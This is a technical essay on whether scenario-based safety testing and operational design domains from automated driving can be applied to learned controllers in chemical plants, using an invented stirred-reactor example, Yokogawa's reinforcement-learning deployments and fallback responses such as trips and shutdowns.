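# Scenario-based safety testing in automated driving as a template for process control

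## How automated driving is tested by scenario, and what a learned process controller does

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. Before release, its developers need evidence that it is safe enough, and much of it comes from scenario-based testing. A scenario is a starting state and the sequence of events and conditions that follows it. For example, a van in the next lane of a wet motorway pulls in twenty metres ahead and brakes. Developers collect scenarios, test the system in them, and use the results to estimate the risk on the road.

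Some chemical and gas plants now have a related problem. Engineers have traditionally written a plant's control rules by hand, but a learned process controller gets its rule for setting valves, flows or setpoints from training on data or simulation. Engineers usually can't check such a rule by reading it, so they have to judge the controller largely by watching what it does, and someone has to choose the conditions to test it in.

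### Why test mileage is not enough

The simplest way to test a car is to drive it. But serious crashes are rare per mile, even with ordinary human drivers, so a test fleet can drive a very long distance without one and still show little about how often they would happen. After a large change to the software, results from earlier miles may no longer apply. Most miles also test little, because the system has few chances to go wrong when the car is following another at a steady speed.

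A developer who tests by scenario can run the van's manoeuvre a thousand times in a week, with a different gap and speed each time. Miles on the road include each situation about as often as it really occurs, but a collection of simulated cut-ins contains no information about how many a driver meets in a year, or about situations that nobody put in the collection. Developers have to get both kinds of information from other sources.

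Learned software is another reason to test by scenario. Traditional automotive safety engineering, called functional safety, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a failed processor. A system that recognises its surroundings by machine learning can behave dangerously even when every part works. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes two ways this happens. The system may react unpredictably to an event unlike its training data, or it may respond inconsistently to nearly identical inputs. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses. Checking for broken parts can't find them, so developers have to look for the situations that trigger them.

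### From a stated domain to a safety case

Scenario-based testing begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. For a motorway system, these might include the type of road, a top speed and a limit on rainfall.

The international standard *Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) gives guidance on the next steps. The development team writes down the safety properties that a set of tests must show, called safety test objectives, and the point at which testing may end. It then specifies the relevant scenario space and searches it for risk factors, which ISO defines as conditions of a scenario that raise the probability or severity of harm. A scenario with at least one risk factor is critical. A scenario is hazardous if harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it, so a run still counts against the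 system if the van's driver swerves out of the way in time.

The team next needs tests that represent the whole space, including the parts where it has no particular reason to expect trouble. It can describe the same scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a vehicle cuts in". A logical scenario adds a range for the gap and for each speed. A test needs a concrete scenario, which gives every parameter a single value.

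Testers then run each concrete scenario in simulation, on a closed course or on the road, the options that the standards catalogue iTeh lists in its description of ISO's framework. Simulation is cheap and injures nobody, but its results are only as good as its models of tyres, sensors and other drivers, and ISO devotes an annex to the qualification of virtual test platforms. A test track has real tyres and real rain but allows far fewer runs. Public roads expose the vehicle to behaviour that no one thought to model, but the tester cannot choose when it occurs. Patel and colleagues also mention intermediate steps, which test the software alone, the real electronics connected to a simulated world, or the complete vehicle.

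After the runs, the team judges each result against its pass criteria and the whole set against the safety test objectives. The results go into a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its domain. Fleet monitoring continues after release because an unexpected event on the road may reveal a missing scenario or a domain that the developers defined too broadly. In either case, they return to an earlier step.

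ISO distinguishes an analysis that starts from the scenario space from one that starts from the system. It compares them to fault tree analysis, which works back from a harmful event to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from the failure of a part. The standard concentrates on the scenario space. It takes account of general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but deliberately leaves aside the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning algorithm. Developers can therefore reuse the results for a different driving system as long as the scenario space is the same, although the exact values that make a scenario worst still depend on details such as where the sensors sit. Because the most reusable part of the method contains the least about the learned component, anyone who borrows it for a learned controller will have to add the system-based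 analysis as well.

### The layers of process control

This section uses a hypothetical reactor, with invented figures, to illustrate plant control. It is a stirred tank that holds 5 cubic metres of liquid at 85 °C. Feed flows in, product flows out, and the reaction releases 500 kW of heat, which coolant in a jacket around the tank carries away. Warming the contents by 1 °C takes 20 MJ, roughly what the same volume of water would need.

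If all heat removal stopped while the reaction continued at the same rate, the temperature would rise at 500 kW ÷ 20 MJ per °C, which is 0.025 °C per second or 1.5 °C per minute. It would go from 85 °C to 105 °C in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Most reactions speed up as they get warmer, so the operators of a real reactor would probably have less time.

At the bottom of the control system are instruments that measure temperature, level, pressure and flow, and valves that change the flows. A feedback loop connects one measurement to one valve. An operator or a higher layer gives the loop a setpoint, here 85 °C, and the loop moves the coolant valve according to the error, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. Nearly always the rule is some version of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning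 for Chemical Processes*, give it in a form that amounts to this:

valve position = K × [ e + (sum of all errors so far) ÷ τᵢ + τ_d × (change in e since the last step) ]

Here e is the current error, and an engineer chooses the three constants K, τᵢ and τ_d. The first term reacts to the current error. The sum grows while any error remains, which removes a small persistent offset, and the last term damps the response when the temperature is changing fast. For a coolant valve, K is negative, so a reactor above its setpoint gets more coolant. Constants that suit the reactor at 85 °C may suit it badly at 70 °C, because the reaction does not respond linearly to temperature.

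Many plants run model predictive control above the PID loops. This layer uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate how the plant would respond to various sequences of moves. It picks the best sequence that respects the plant's limits and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. In the usual arrangement, as Bloor and colleagues describe it, model predictive control passes setpoints down to the PID loops, and a slower layer above it, called real-time optimisation, calculates the most profitable operating point. This arrangement depends on the accuracy of the model.

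Human operators monitor the plant from a control room through the distributed control system, the plant-wide computer system that runs the loops and displays the measurements. They change setpoints and take over valves by hand when the automatic layers control the process poorly. The trip is an automatic protective action by a safety system separate from all of these layers. On the example reactor, it closes the feed valve at 105 °C, whatever the controller is doing.

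A learned controller can work at several levels of this structure. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A*, Hiroaki Kanokogi of the Japanese automation company Yokogawa describes AI that suggests setpoints to an operator, AI that enters setpoints into existing loops, and AI that moves the valves directly. An operator can ignore a bad suggestion, and a PID loop will at least move the process toward a bad setpoint in a familiar way, but a bad valve position affects the plant immediately. On the example reactor, the learned controller sets both the feed and the coolant.

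Developers usually train such a controller by reinforcement learning. At each step the controller receives the measured state of the process and chooses an action, and a reward function scores the result. Training adjusts the controller's rule to maximise the expected sum of the rewards, normally with later rewards counting for less. For the reactor, the reward might rise with each kilogram of product and fall with each degree away from 85 °C. Bloor and colleagues note that developers generally train in simulation for safety reasons, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on the simulation's accuracy. Because training maximises an average, a coolant failure that occurs in one training run out of ten thousand barely affects the score, however badly the controller handles it, unless developers make such failures common or their penalty very large.

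The same paper demonstrates the problem on a small scale with a simulated stirred reactor. A learned controller with a PID controller built into it followed its setpoints better than an ordinary learned controller, especially when the setpoints lay outside the training range. It also coped better with a disturbance that the training had not included. This is one simulated reactor, but the direction of the result is what one would expect from the weaknesses of learned driving software.

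### Yokogawa's distillation column

The best-known deployment began as a field test at a chemical plant belonging to the Japanese company JSR. Yokogawa (2022) announced that a reinforcement-learning controller had run part of the plant for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP).

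The controller operated two valves on a distillation column, a narrower task than the announcement's phrase "ran a chemical plant" suggests. The column separates butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to hold the liquid in the column at a suitable level and keep the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Rain and snow disturbed the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. The plant's existing automatic control had not managed these valves, and operators had been setting them by hand.

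Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They then checked its behaviour against past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, operators at this stage typed the controller's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. The controller acted directly only after these checks, with the plant's existing interlocks still in force, emergency shutdown and fire protection in place, and a planned response in case the AI malfunctioned.

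Staff could also switch the controller off. In Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the production team recalls that operators rang him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. His team was not worried, because the plant could always return to normal operation. But for these two valves, normal operation had meant a skilled person setting them by hand, and that skill may fade if the controller does the job for years.

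This procedure already partly resembles the driving method. It moves from simulation to supervised operation to live use, and the old operating records served as a kind of scenario collection. Yokogawa has not published a list of the disturbances tested or any measure of how much of the column's operating range they covered. Kanokogi says training took only about 30 learning trials, and he attributes the low number to the plant knowledge built into the algorithm. Whatever their length, 30 trials can cover only a limited number of different upsets, the disturbances and faults that take a process away from normal operation.

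JSR's rubber business has since become ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that the new company had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa observed no problems during the test, although outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It also reported that steam consumption was 40% lower than under manual control. According to the customer story, the controller is still in routine use and holds the level within about 5% of its target.

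Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the control model changed during the year. In its 2023 announcement, the company says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. But according to the customer story, a new and more stable version went into service in April 2022, after such a shutdown. There may have been more than one shutdown, or the revision may have been unrelated to the modifications. Either way, it isn't safe to treat the year as a trial of a single unchanged controller.

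Yokogawa (2025) then announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, after a three-phase rollout. Initial results showed 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and around 5% less electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the engineers first tried the agents in a simulator against a wide range of process disturbances, but does not list them. Yokogawa is also turning the technology into a product. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's main control system with AI functions as standard and support for "AI control", on sale from 19 November 2026.

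Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor and its customers, and even if accurate, it describes ordinary operation. A fault that occurs once in ten years has about a 1% chance of occurring in a given 35 days and about a 10% chance in a given year. A clean record over either period, like uneventful test mileage, is therefore weak evidence about rare faults. Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", and a test method would have to measure that extent.

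### A general method, or a method for traffic

There are two opposed expectations about whether engineers can use the scenario method from automated driving to stress-test learned controllers of chemical and utility processes.

One view is that the method is general. ISO's definition of a risk factor doesn't require a vehicle. A half-blocked coolant line on the example reactor raises the probability of harm, just as a wet road does. The definition of a hazardous scenario is also useful for the reactor. If the learned controller lets the temperature climb and only the trip at 105 °C prevents an accident, the scenario is hazardous, even though the plant might record the day as a success for its protection system. On this view, a plant engineer needs to replace roads and vehicles with flows and temperatures but can keep the rest of the method.

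The opposite expectation is that the method works because of particular features of traffic. A cut-in is much the same for every make of car, so many developers can use the same scenarios, and a manufacturer can spread the cost of testing over a whole fleet. The reactor may be the only one of its kind. A cut-in also lasts only seconds and depends little on what the car was doing an hour earlier, whereas the reactor still contains heat and unreacted feed from earlier decisions. Even within driving, ISO restricts its framework to limited-access highways and allows results to be reused only where the scenario space is the same.

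The two expectations imply different results for the example reactor. If the method is general, an engineer should be able to write down the reactor's domain, derive a finite set of upsets from it, and say how much of the domain a set of simulated runs has covered. If the method works only for traffic, one of those steps will fail because it depends on something that roads provide and a single reactor does not.

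## The operational design domain and the operating envelope of a plant

The usual definition of the operational design domain comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, reproduces the definition, which describes the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". Under this definition, the conditions can restrict the weather, place or time of day, and can require that certain road or traffic features be present or absent.

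ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a format for describing such domains and sorts their conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers roads, junctions and other fixed features. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections, and the dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself. A scenario adds events to these conditions, such as a van pulling in and braking on a wet motorway.

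### Designed for, encountered and trained on

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other domains. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where someone wants to use the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The target domain is often larger than the ODD. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will list everything that can occur in the target domain, so it asks for objective boundaries and for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses one.

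With a learned system, developers also have to know which conditions the training data covered. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of a take-off function specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. In the example, there is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train the model, so its domain starts at sea level and other parts of the system have to handle lower altitudes.

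The reactor from the first section could have the same gaps. Suppose its ODD allows cooling water from 10 to 30 °C, the water reaches 32 °C in a hot summer, and the training simulator covered only 12 to 26 °C. At 28 °C, the controller is inside its ODD but outside its training data, so a test there is probably more useful than another one at 20 °C. At 32 °C, the controller is outside its ODD and should no longer control the reactor.

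A domain inferred from data alone, without a specification, can leave out much of the real domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tested this approach on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real domain they knew. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that their method placed inside the domain belonged there. But the method found only 59% of the points that belonged to the vertical domain and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

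Plant records would probably do worse, because the existing controls hold the reactor near 85 °C and years of data may contain almost nothing at 95 °C. Christensen and colleagues also warn that a domain derived this way reflects where data are dense, so it includes an unsafe condition if the plant or aircraft has often operated in that condition.

### What plants already write down

A plant's operating envelope is the set of process-variable ranges within which its designers and permits allow it to run. Engineers usually record it across several documents, each written for a different purpose.

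The design basis is the set of assumptions engineers used to size the equipment. For the example reactor, it would include the expected feed, a maximum cooling-water temperature and a heat load of 500 kW plus some margin. It is the closest of these documents to an ODD because it mostly describes what reaches the plant from outside. But it describes the plant as its designers imagined it, perhaps twenty years ago. It does not show a tester how dirty the cooling jacket is now, which instruments are away for repair, or what the operators may do while the controller is running.

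Safe operating limits are the highest and lowest values of temperature, pressure, level or flow that engineers consider safe. The reactor's upper temperature limit might be 110 °C, a little above the trip at 105 °C. Such a limit applies whatever the cause, so it doesn't include feed or weather conditions. It also usually covers only one variable. A tank at 100 °C is much less dangerous with little unreacted feed in it than with a lot, but the temperature limit is the same in both cases.

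Integrity operating windows protect equipment from damage that develops over months or years, such as corrosion and cracking. If chloride in the cooling water corrodes the jacket, for instance, engineers set a maximum chloride level, often with a deadline for responding when it is exceeded. Because the windows cover only this slow damage, a controller could stay inside all of them and still handle a coolant failure badly.

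Controller constraints are the limits that a model predictive controller applies when it chooses its moves, such as 82 to 88 °C in the tank and a coolant valve between 5% and 95% open. They are precise, but operators adjust them during a shift, and many controllers temporarily relax a temperature constraint if no sequence of moves can satisfy it. They are also set on the assumption that the instruments work and the model still fits the plant.

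### The controller makes its own conditions

Apart from the design basis, these documents mostly list ranges of process variables. The easiest way to define the reactor's ODD would be to copy those ranges, such as 80 to 90 °C for temperature and 60 to 80% for level, but there is a serious objection to this.

1. A domain for testing should consist of conditions that the system has to cope with and cannot choose for itself.
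2. Most conditions on a road are of this kind. An automated car doesn't make the rain or decide how many lanes there are.
3. Most of a reactor's state is not. The temperature at noon depends largely on what the controller did with the feed and the coolant during the morning.
4. So a domain written as ranges of temperature and level is partly a description of how the controller behaves.

This matters most when the controller fails. Suppose it reacts too slowly to warmer cooling water and the tank reaches 93 °C. Under the copied domain, the reactor has left its ODD, and the developer can reply that nobody designed the controller for 93 °C. The developer could make the same excuse for any control failure bad enough to take the plant out of the domain.

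The second premise is mostly true, but an operational design domain can also include limits on the vehicle's own behaviour. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph, and speed is something the vehicle controls. Regulators disagree about whether such limits belong in the definition. In brief drafting comments reproduced in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, China wants the term to cover only the vehicle's external environment, while the UK counts the maximum speed as part of the domain.

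The difference hardly matters in practice for a car, because it can slow down from 27 mph within a second or two. A reactor cools much more slowly. To get from 93 °C back to 85 °C, it has to lose 8 °C × 20 MJ/°C = 160 MJ. If the jacket can remove 600 kW and the reaction keeps producing 500 kW, that takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The controller could shorten this by cutting the feed, but it would still have to operate for some time in a state that its earlier moves had produced.

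The premise about plants seems right to me only with the word "largely" in it, since feed and weather disturb the temperature too.

### Writing the reactor's domain from outside

Keeping the temperature out of the domain avoids the objection. The ODD consists of the external influences on the reactor and the condition of its equipment. The temperature range becomes a requirement that the controller has to meet whenever the ODD's conditions hold, so a controller that lets the tank reach 93 °C on an ordinary summer day has failed inside its domain. There is a precedent in driving for including the equipment's condition, since ISO 34503 has an annex on adding vehicle-internal conditions to an ODD.

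With invented figures, and assuming a catalyst that slowly loses its activity, the reactor's domain might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the plant knows |
|---|---|---|
| Feed composition | Reactant at 90–105% of design concentration; no unlisted component above 0.1% | Online analyser for the reactant, daily laboratory sample for the rest |
| Cooling water | 10–30 °C at the inlet | Thermometer |
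| Fouling | Jacket transfers at least 75% as much heat as when clean | Calculation from coolant flow and temperatures |
| Cooling capacity | At least 600 kW with the tank at 85 °C and the coolant valve fully open | Calculation from the two rows above |
| Catalyst | At least 70% of fresh activity | No direct measurement |
| Instruments in service | Both tank thermometers, agreeing within 1 °C; level; coolant flow and temperatures; feed analyser | Self-diagnosis and comparison |
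| Other equipment | Stirrer running, both valves responding, trip in service | Status signals |
| Operating mode | Continuous production; no start-up, shutdown or cleaning | Control system |
| Operator actions | May change the production target by up to 5% an hour, and may switch the controller off at any time; may switch it on only between 80 and 90 °C; may not move its valves by hand while it is on | Control system log |

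The table needs a cooling-capacity row because separate ranges for jacket condition and water temperature aren't enough. Suppose a clean jacket removes 12 kW for every degree between the tank and the water. With the tank at 85 °C and water at 30 °C, it can remove 12 × 55 = 660 kW. A jacket at 75% of clean capacity, with water at 10 °C, can remove 9 × 75 = 675 kW. Both figures are comfortably above the heat the reaction produces. But a jacket at 75% with water at 30 °C removes only 9 × 55 = 495 kW, which is less than the reaction produces, so no controller could hold 85 °C at full production. Christensen and colleagues observe that the range of a single parameter is often evident, while the interactions between parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand. One multiplication was enough to find the interaction in this example, but the table for a real plant has many more rows.

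The domain also needs a rule for values it does not list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) borrows two settings from an ASAM standard. A restrictive entry excludes every value it does not list, and a permissive entry includes them. If the reactor's first row were permissive and read "feed from supplier A", it would include any impurity in that feed. The limit on unlisted components makes the row restrictive, but it requires a daily laboratory sample.

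The last row still contains one range of tank temperatures. This is acceptable because the controller has not yet influenced the temperature when an operator switches it on.

Fouling and catalyst activity are harder to defend as outside conditions. They are effectively fixed over an hour, but over several months they depend partly on how hot the controller ran the tank and how often it let the temperature swing. A controller that fouls its own jacket badly enough will eventually leave the domain, where the requirements no longer apply to it. This is the same problem as in the objection, only slower. Engineers could add a requirement, for example that the jacket may not foul faster than it did under the old controls, but they would need months of operation or a good fouling model to check it.

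### How aviation, farming and rail changed the concept

Kaakai and colleagues, whose work feeds into a planned aviation standard for learned systems, conclude that automotive guidance cannot be applied directly to safety-critical aircraft products, for institutional reasons. Aviation is regulated differently, demands stricter evidence, and needs new methods to fit its existing engineering practices. Similar objections could apply in the process industries, which have their own hazard studies and separate safety systems. Kaakai and colleagues still keep the concept of an operational design domain, and their objections are not evidence that it fails outside traffic.

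They describe a domain by environmental parameters, operational parameters and system health. System health covers whether the product must work only when everything is intact or also with a worn part or a failed sensor. The reactor's rows on fouling and instruments serve the same purpose. But the operational parameters include altitude, airspeed and pitch, which an aircraft's own controls largely determine, so aviation seems at first to do what the objection warns against.

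The two approaches are compatible if they apply to different levels. Aviation engineers define a domain for the whole product, then allocate parts of it to subsystems and finally to the learned model. The model receives temperature or altitude as an input, and testers have to know the range of inputs over which it must give sensible outputs. The reactor controller's input range should be wider than 80 to 90 °C, because the controller may have to act at 93 °C after an upset. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, follows this division for a collision-avoidance system. He defined one domain for the whole system, then translated its conditions into the inputs each of the two learned parts receives and defined a separate domain for each part.

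A specified domain can look complete and still be missing a requirement. In the aviation take-off example, the domain ends at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often go faster than that during take-off. Either the design excludes cargo aircraft, or someone forgot a requirement and the omission will be discovered in service. Plant operators could likewise discover a missing requirement when the plant changes supplier.

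Farming is closer to the reactor than road driving is in one respect, because a farm machine changes the field it works in. Felske and colleagues found that existing frameworks did not describe this, so they added a process category to the ODD and a seventh layer, for processes, to a six-layer model that German researchers had developed for road scenarios. Each entry in the process category has a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For instance, crop height changes from 70 cm to 20 cm when the crop meets the cutter bar.

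They then check the domain against scenarios and revise whichever is wrong. For a hypothetical autonomous tractor, they first included all fields in Europe. One scenario put the tractor in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, so they limited the domain to slopes of up to 10%. Another had a pedestrian crossing a snow-covered field, so they excluded snow and frozen ground. An engineer could check the reactor's table against scenarios in the same way, which should catch cases like warm water with a fouled jacket.

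The process entries transfer less well because they suit slow or sudden changes with a clear trigger, such as a catalyst replacement. The amount of unreacted feed in the tank changes continuously with every move of the feed valve, so describing it requires a simulation of the reactor rather than a list of states before and after each change.

The rail example mainly adds that an operational design domain needs upkeep. *Railway AI Systems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, recommends separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported, so that engineers can find the gaps between them. It stresses that rail systems stay in service for a long time, as plants do. A companion piece, Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, notes that high automation already works where the surroundings are tightly restricted, as with driverless underground trains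 or robots in safety cages. A fenced reactor meets that condition only partly, because the fence keeps out people and vehicles, while the difficult conditions in the table arrive through pipes or develop inside the tank.

### When nobody measures the condition that matters

An operational design domain protects a plant only if somebody notices when the plant has left it. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. ISO 34503 specifies how to write the conditions but does not cover requirements for monitoring them.

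An exclusion can be clear on paper but impossible to enforce. Felske and colleagues exclude people over two metres tall from their imaginary tractor's domain because its algorithms might mistake them for trees. A tractor that makes this mistake has left its domain but cannot detect that it has, because it has not recognised the person.

Most rows of the reactor's table have an instrument or a calculation behind them. Catalyst activity does not, and the arithmetic shows how well a change can hide. Assume that the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted feed, and that feed spends an hour in the tank on average. The fraction that reacts is then

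X = 9a ÷ (1 + 9a)

where a is the catalyst's activity relative to fresh, and the 9 is an invented constant for this reaction at 85 °C. Fresh catalyst converts 90% of the feed and releases 500 kW. At half activity, well outside the domain, conversion is still 82% and the reactor releases 455 kW. The heat has fallen by only 9%, but the share of unreacted feed has risen from 10% to 18%.

That feed can still release heat. If feeding and cooling both stopped and everything left in the tank reacted, the temperature would rise by about 10 °C with fresh catalyst and about 18 °C at half activity. Starting from 85 °C, the half-activity case would end at 103 °C, just below the trip temperature.

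A fresh catalyst with feed 9% weaker than usual, a case inside the domain, would also release 455 kW and would leave slightly less unreacted feed than normal. An engineer needs a working feed analyser to tell this harmless case from the bad one, because the cooling load is the same in both. That is a good reason to list the analyser as a condition. Even then, a small error in the coolant flow reading could hide much of the 9%.

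Kaakai and colleagues call such data novelty. The points lie inside the domain according to its listed parameters, but would lie outside if the developers had included one more. In their example, a take-off model that ignores air temperature receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet and gives the answer that would be correct for Mach 0.225. They argue that monitoring in service may never detect these points, because if it could, the developers would already have made the missing feature a parameter. This argument is convincing for a parameter nobody thought of, but the reactor's engineers listed catalyst activity in the table, so they can at least look for indirect evidence of it.

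A general-purpose monitor would not find it for them. Christensen and colleagues' method doubles as one. It gives each recorded point a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance, and combines the scores like this:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

Two nearby points that each contribute 0.6 give a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The plant counts as inside its domain while α stays above a threshold, and a gradual fall in α can serve as an early warning. But the formula uses only distances between measured values. If the records include periods of weak feed and the monitor has no feed analysis as an input, the half-dead catalyst gets a high score.

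Developers set the threshold by choosing what share of ordinary operation the monitor may wrongly reject. The aviation test used 10%. On a reactor that runs all day, the monitor could then wrongly report an exit from the envelope for up to 2.4 hours a day, and operators would soon stop believing it. Choosing a smaller share lowers the threshold, which lets more unfamiliar states through.

The remaining ways to track catalyst activity are slower. The laboratory can measure unreacted feed in the product, or engineers can limit the hours that a batch of catalyst stays in use. A limit on hours works for ordinary ageing but not for an impurity that poisons the catalyst in twenty minutes. If the laboratory samples every eight hours, the controller could then run outside its domain for nearly eight hours before anyone knew. If that is too long, engineers can install an analyser on the outlet. Otherwise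 they should test the controller at the lowest catalyst activity that could develop between two samples, and include that activity in the domain.

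## What happens when the system leaves its domain

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, call it unrealistic to assume that an automated system will always stay inside its domain. They ask developers to show that the system remains safe outside the domain when handing control back to a person isn't feasible. Automated cars usually stop in this situation.

The vocabulary standard SAE J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, the right kind of stop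 depends on the place and the fault. A motorway vehicle with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might halt at once.

Leaving the domain is only one reason to stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly thirty reasons and classes flash ice, a failed power supply and violent interference by passengers as failures inside the domain. A fallback therefore has to cope with both faults and unfamiliar conditions.

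The United Nations adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot. "Mitigated" is probably an apt word, because stopping in a traffic lane still carries some risk.

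Such a stop can be dangerous. Several of the researchers on Brettin and colleagues' paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. SAE (2026) pointed out in its drafting proposal *ADS* that the UN text neither defined an unsafe place nor required a report when a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in one.

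The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best the automated system can achieve with whatever still works, from the expected condition, which is the best a fully working automated system could achieve in the same vehicle and surroundings. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable condition may still be a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the automated system has failed. Without this distinction, a badly designed system would pass by definition, because it always reaches its attainable condition.

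A plant needs the same distinction. Suppose the reactor's learned controller loses its feed analyser and can only wait for a trip, although simple control loops could have kept the reactor running at half load. The trip may prevent an accident, but a better response was possible.

### What a plant can do instead of stopping

A plant has more options than a car when a learned controller leaves its domain, and it can use them in sequence. One option is a fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over when the operators or the control system withdraw the learned one.

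| Response | On the example reactor | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | Two PID loops take the feed and coolant valves | The tank is far from the state for which engineers tuned the loops |
| Hold | Both valves stay where they are | Conditions are changing, or a valve is already in a bad position |
| Reduce load | Feed falls to half | Unreacted feed in the tank still releases heat, and downstream units go short |
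| Trip | The safety system closes the feed valve at 105 °C | Cooling has failed and too much unreacted feed remains |
| Shut down | Operators stop the feed, cool the tank and leave it cold or empty | Customers depend on the product, or the restart is hazardous |

Unlike a parked car, which has no kinetic energy left, a reactor still contains chemical energy after its feed is closed. This example assumes that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. If the reactor loses all cooling at 85 °C and the controller closes the feed at once, the unreacted feed in the tank heats it to about 95 °C. If nobody acts, the tank reaches the 105 °C trip in a little over nine minutes, sooner than the 13 minutes calculated earlier for a constant rate. About 4% of the feed in the tank is still unreacted at that point, enough to raise the temperature to 109 °C, just under the safe limit of 110 °C.

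With the catalyst at half activity, about 11% of the reactant remains when the trip acts, and the tank reaches about 116 °C. This exceeds the reactor's limit even though the trip worked correctly. In a real accident at T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, cooling failed during a batch, the reaction ran away, and the explosion killed four people.

A utility has a different problem, because its safe state can endanger the units it supplies. A second learned controller might run the station that pumps cooling water to the reactor and several other units. If that controller leaves its domain and stops the pumps, the station is stable and undamaged, but the reactor starts its nine-minute climb to the trip. The station's lower-risk response is to keep water flowing under simple control, even if the flow is inefficient or some pumps wear faster. In Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability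 in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from a liaison council of three ministries, a plant owner warns that an interruption caused by defective AI would bring huge losses, both in injuries and in money.

After a shutdown, operators have to restart the plant. If they opened the feed to the example reactor and held the tank at 55 °C, the reaction would run at one-eighth of its usual rate, and eventually 47% of the feed in the tank would be unreacted. If cooling then failed and the operators closed the feed, this unreacted material could heat the tank by 47 °C, to 102 °C. Operators would normally warm the tank first, but a restart has many such steps, and operators perform them much less often than the tasks of normal running. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a distillation column during a restart, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

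Driving regulators have given restarts little attention. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. The rules don't specify how the vehicle should rejoin traffic, or what should happen if the cause remains. Kröger and Brettin also report that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part in resuming operation.

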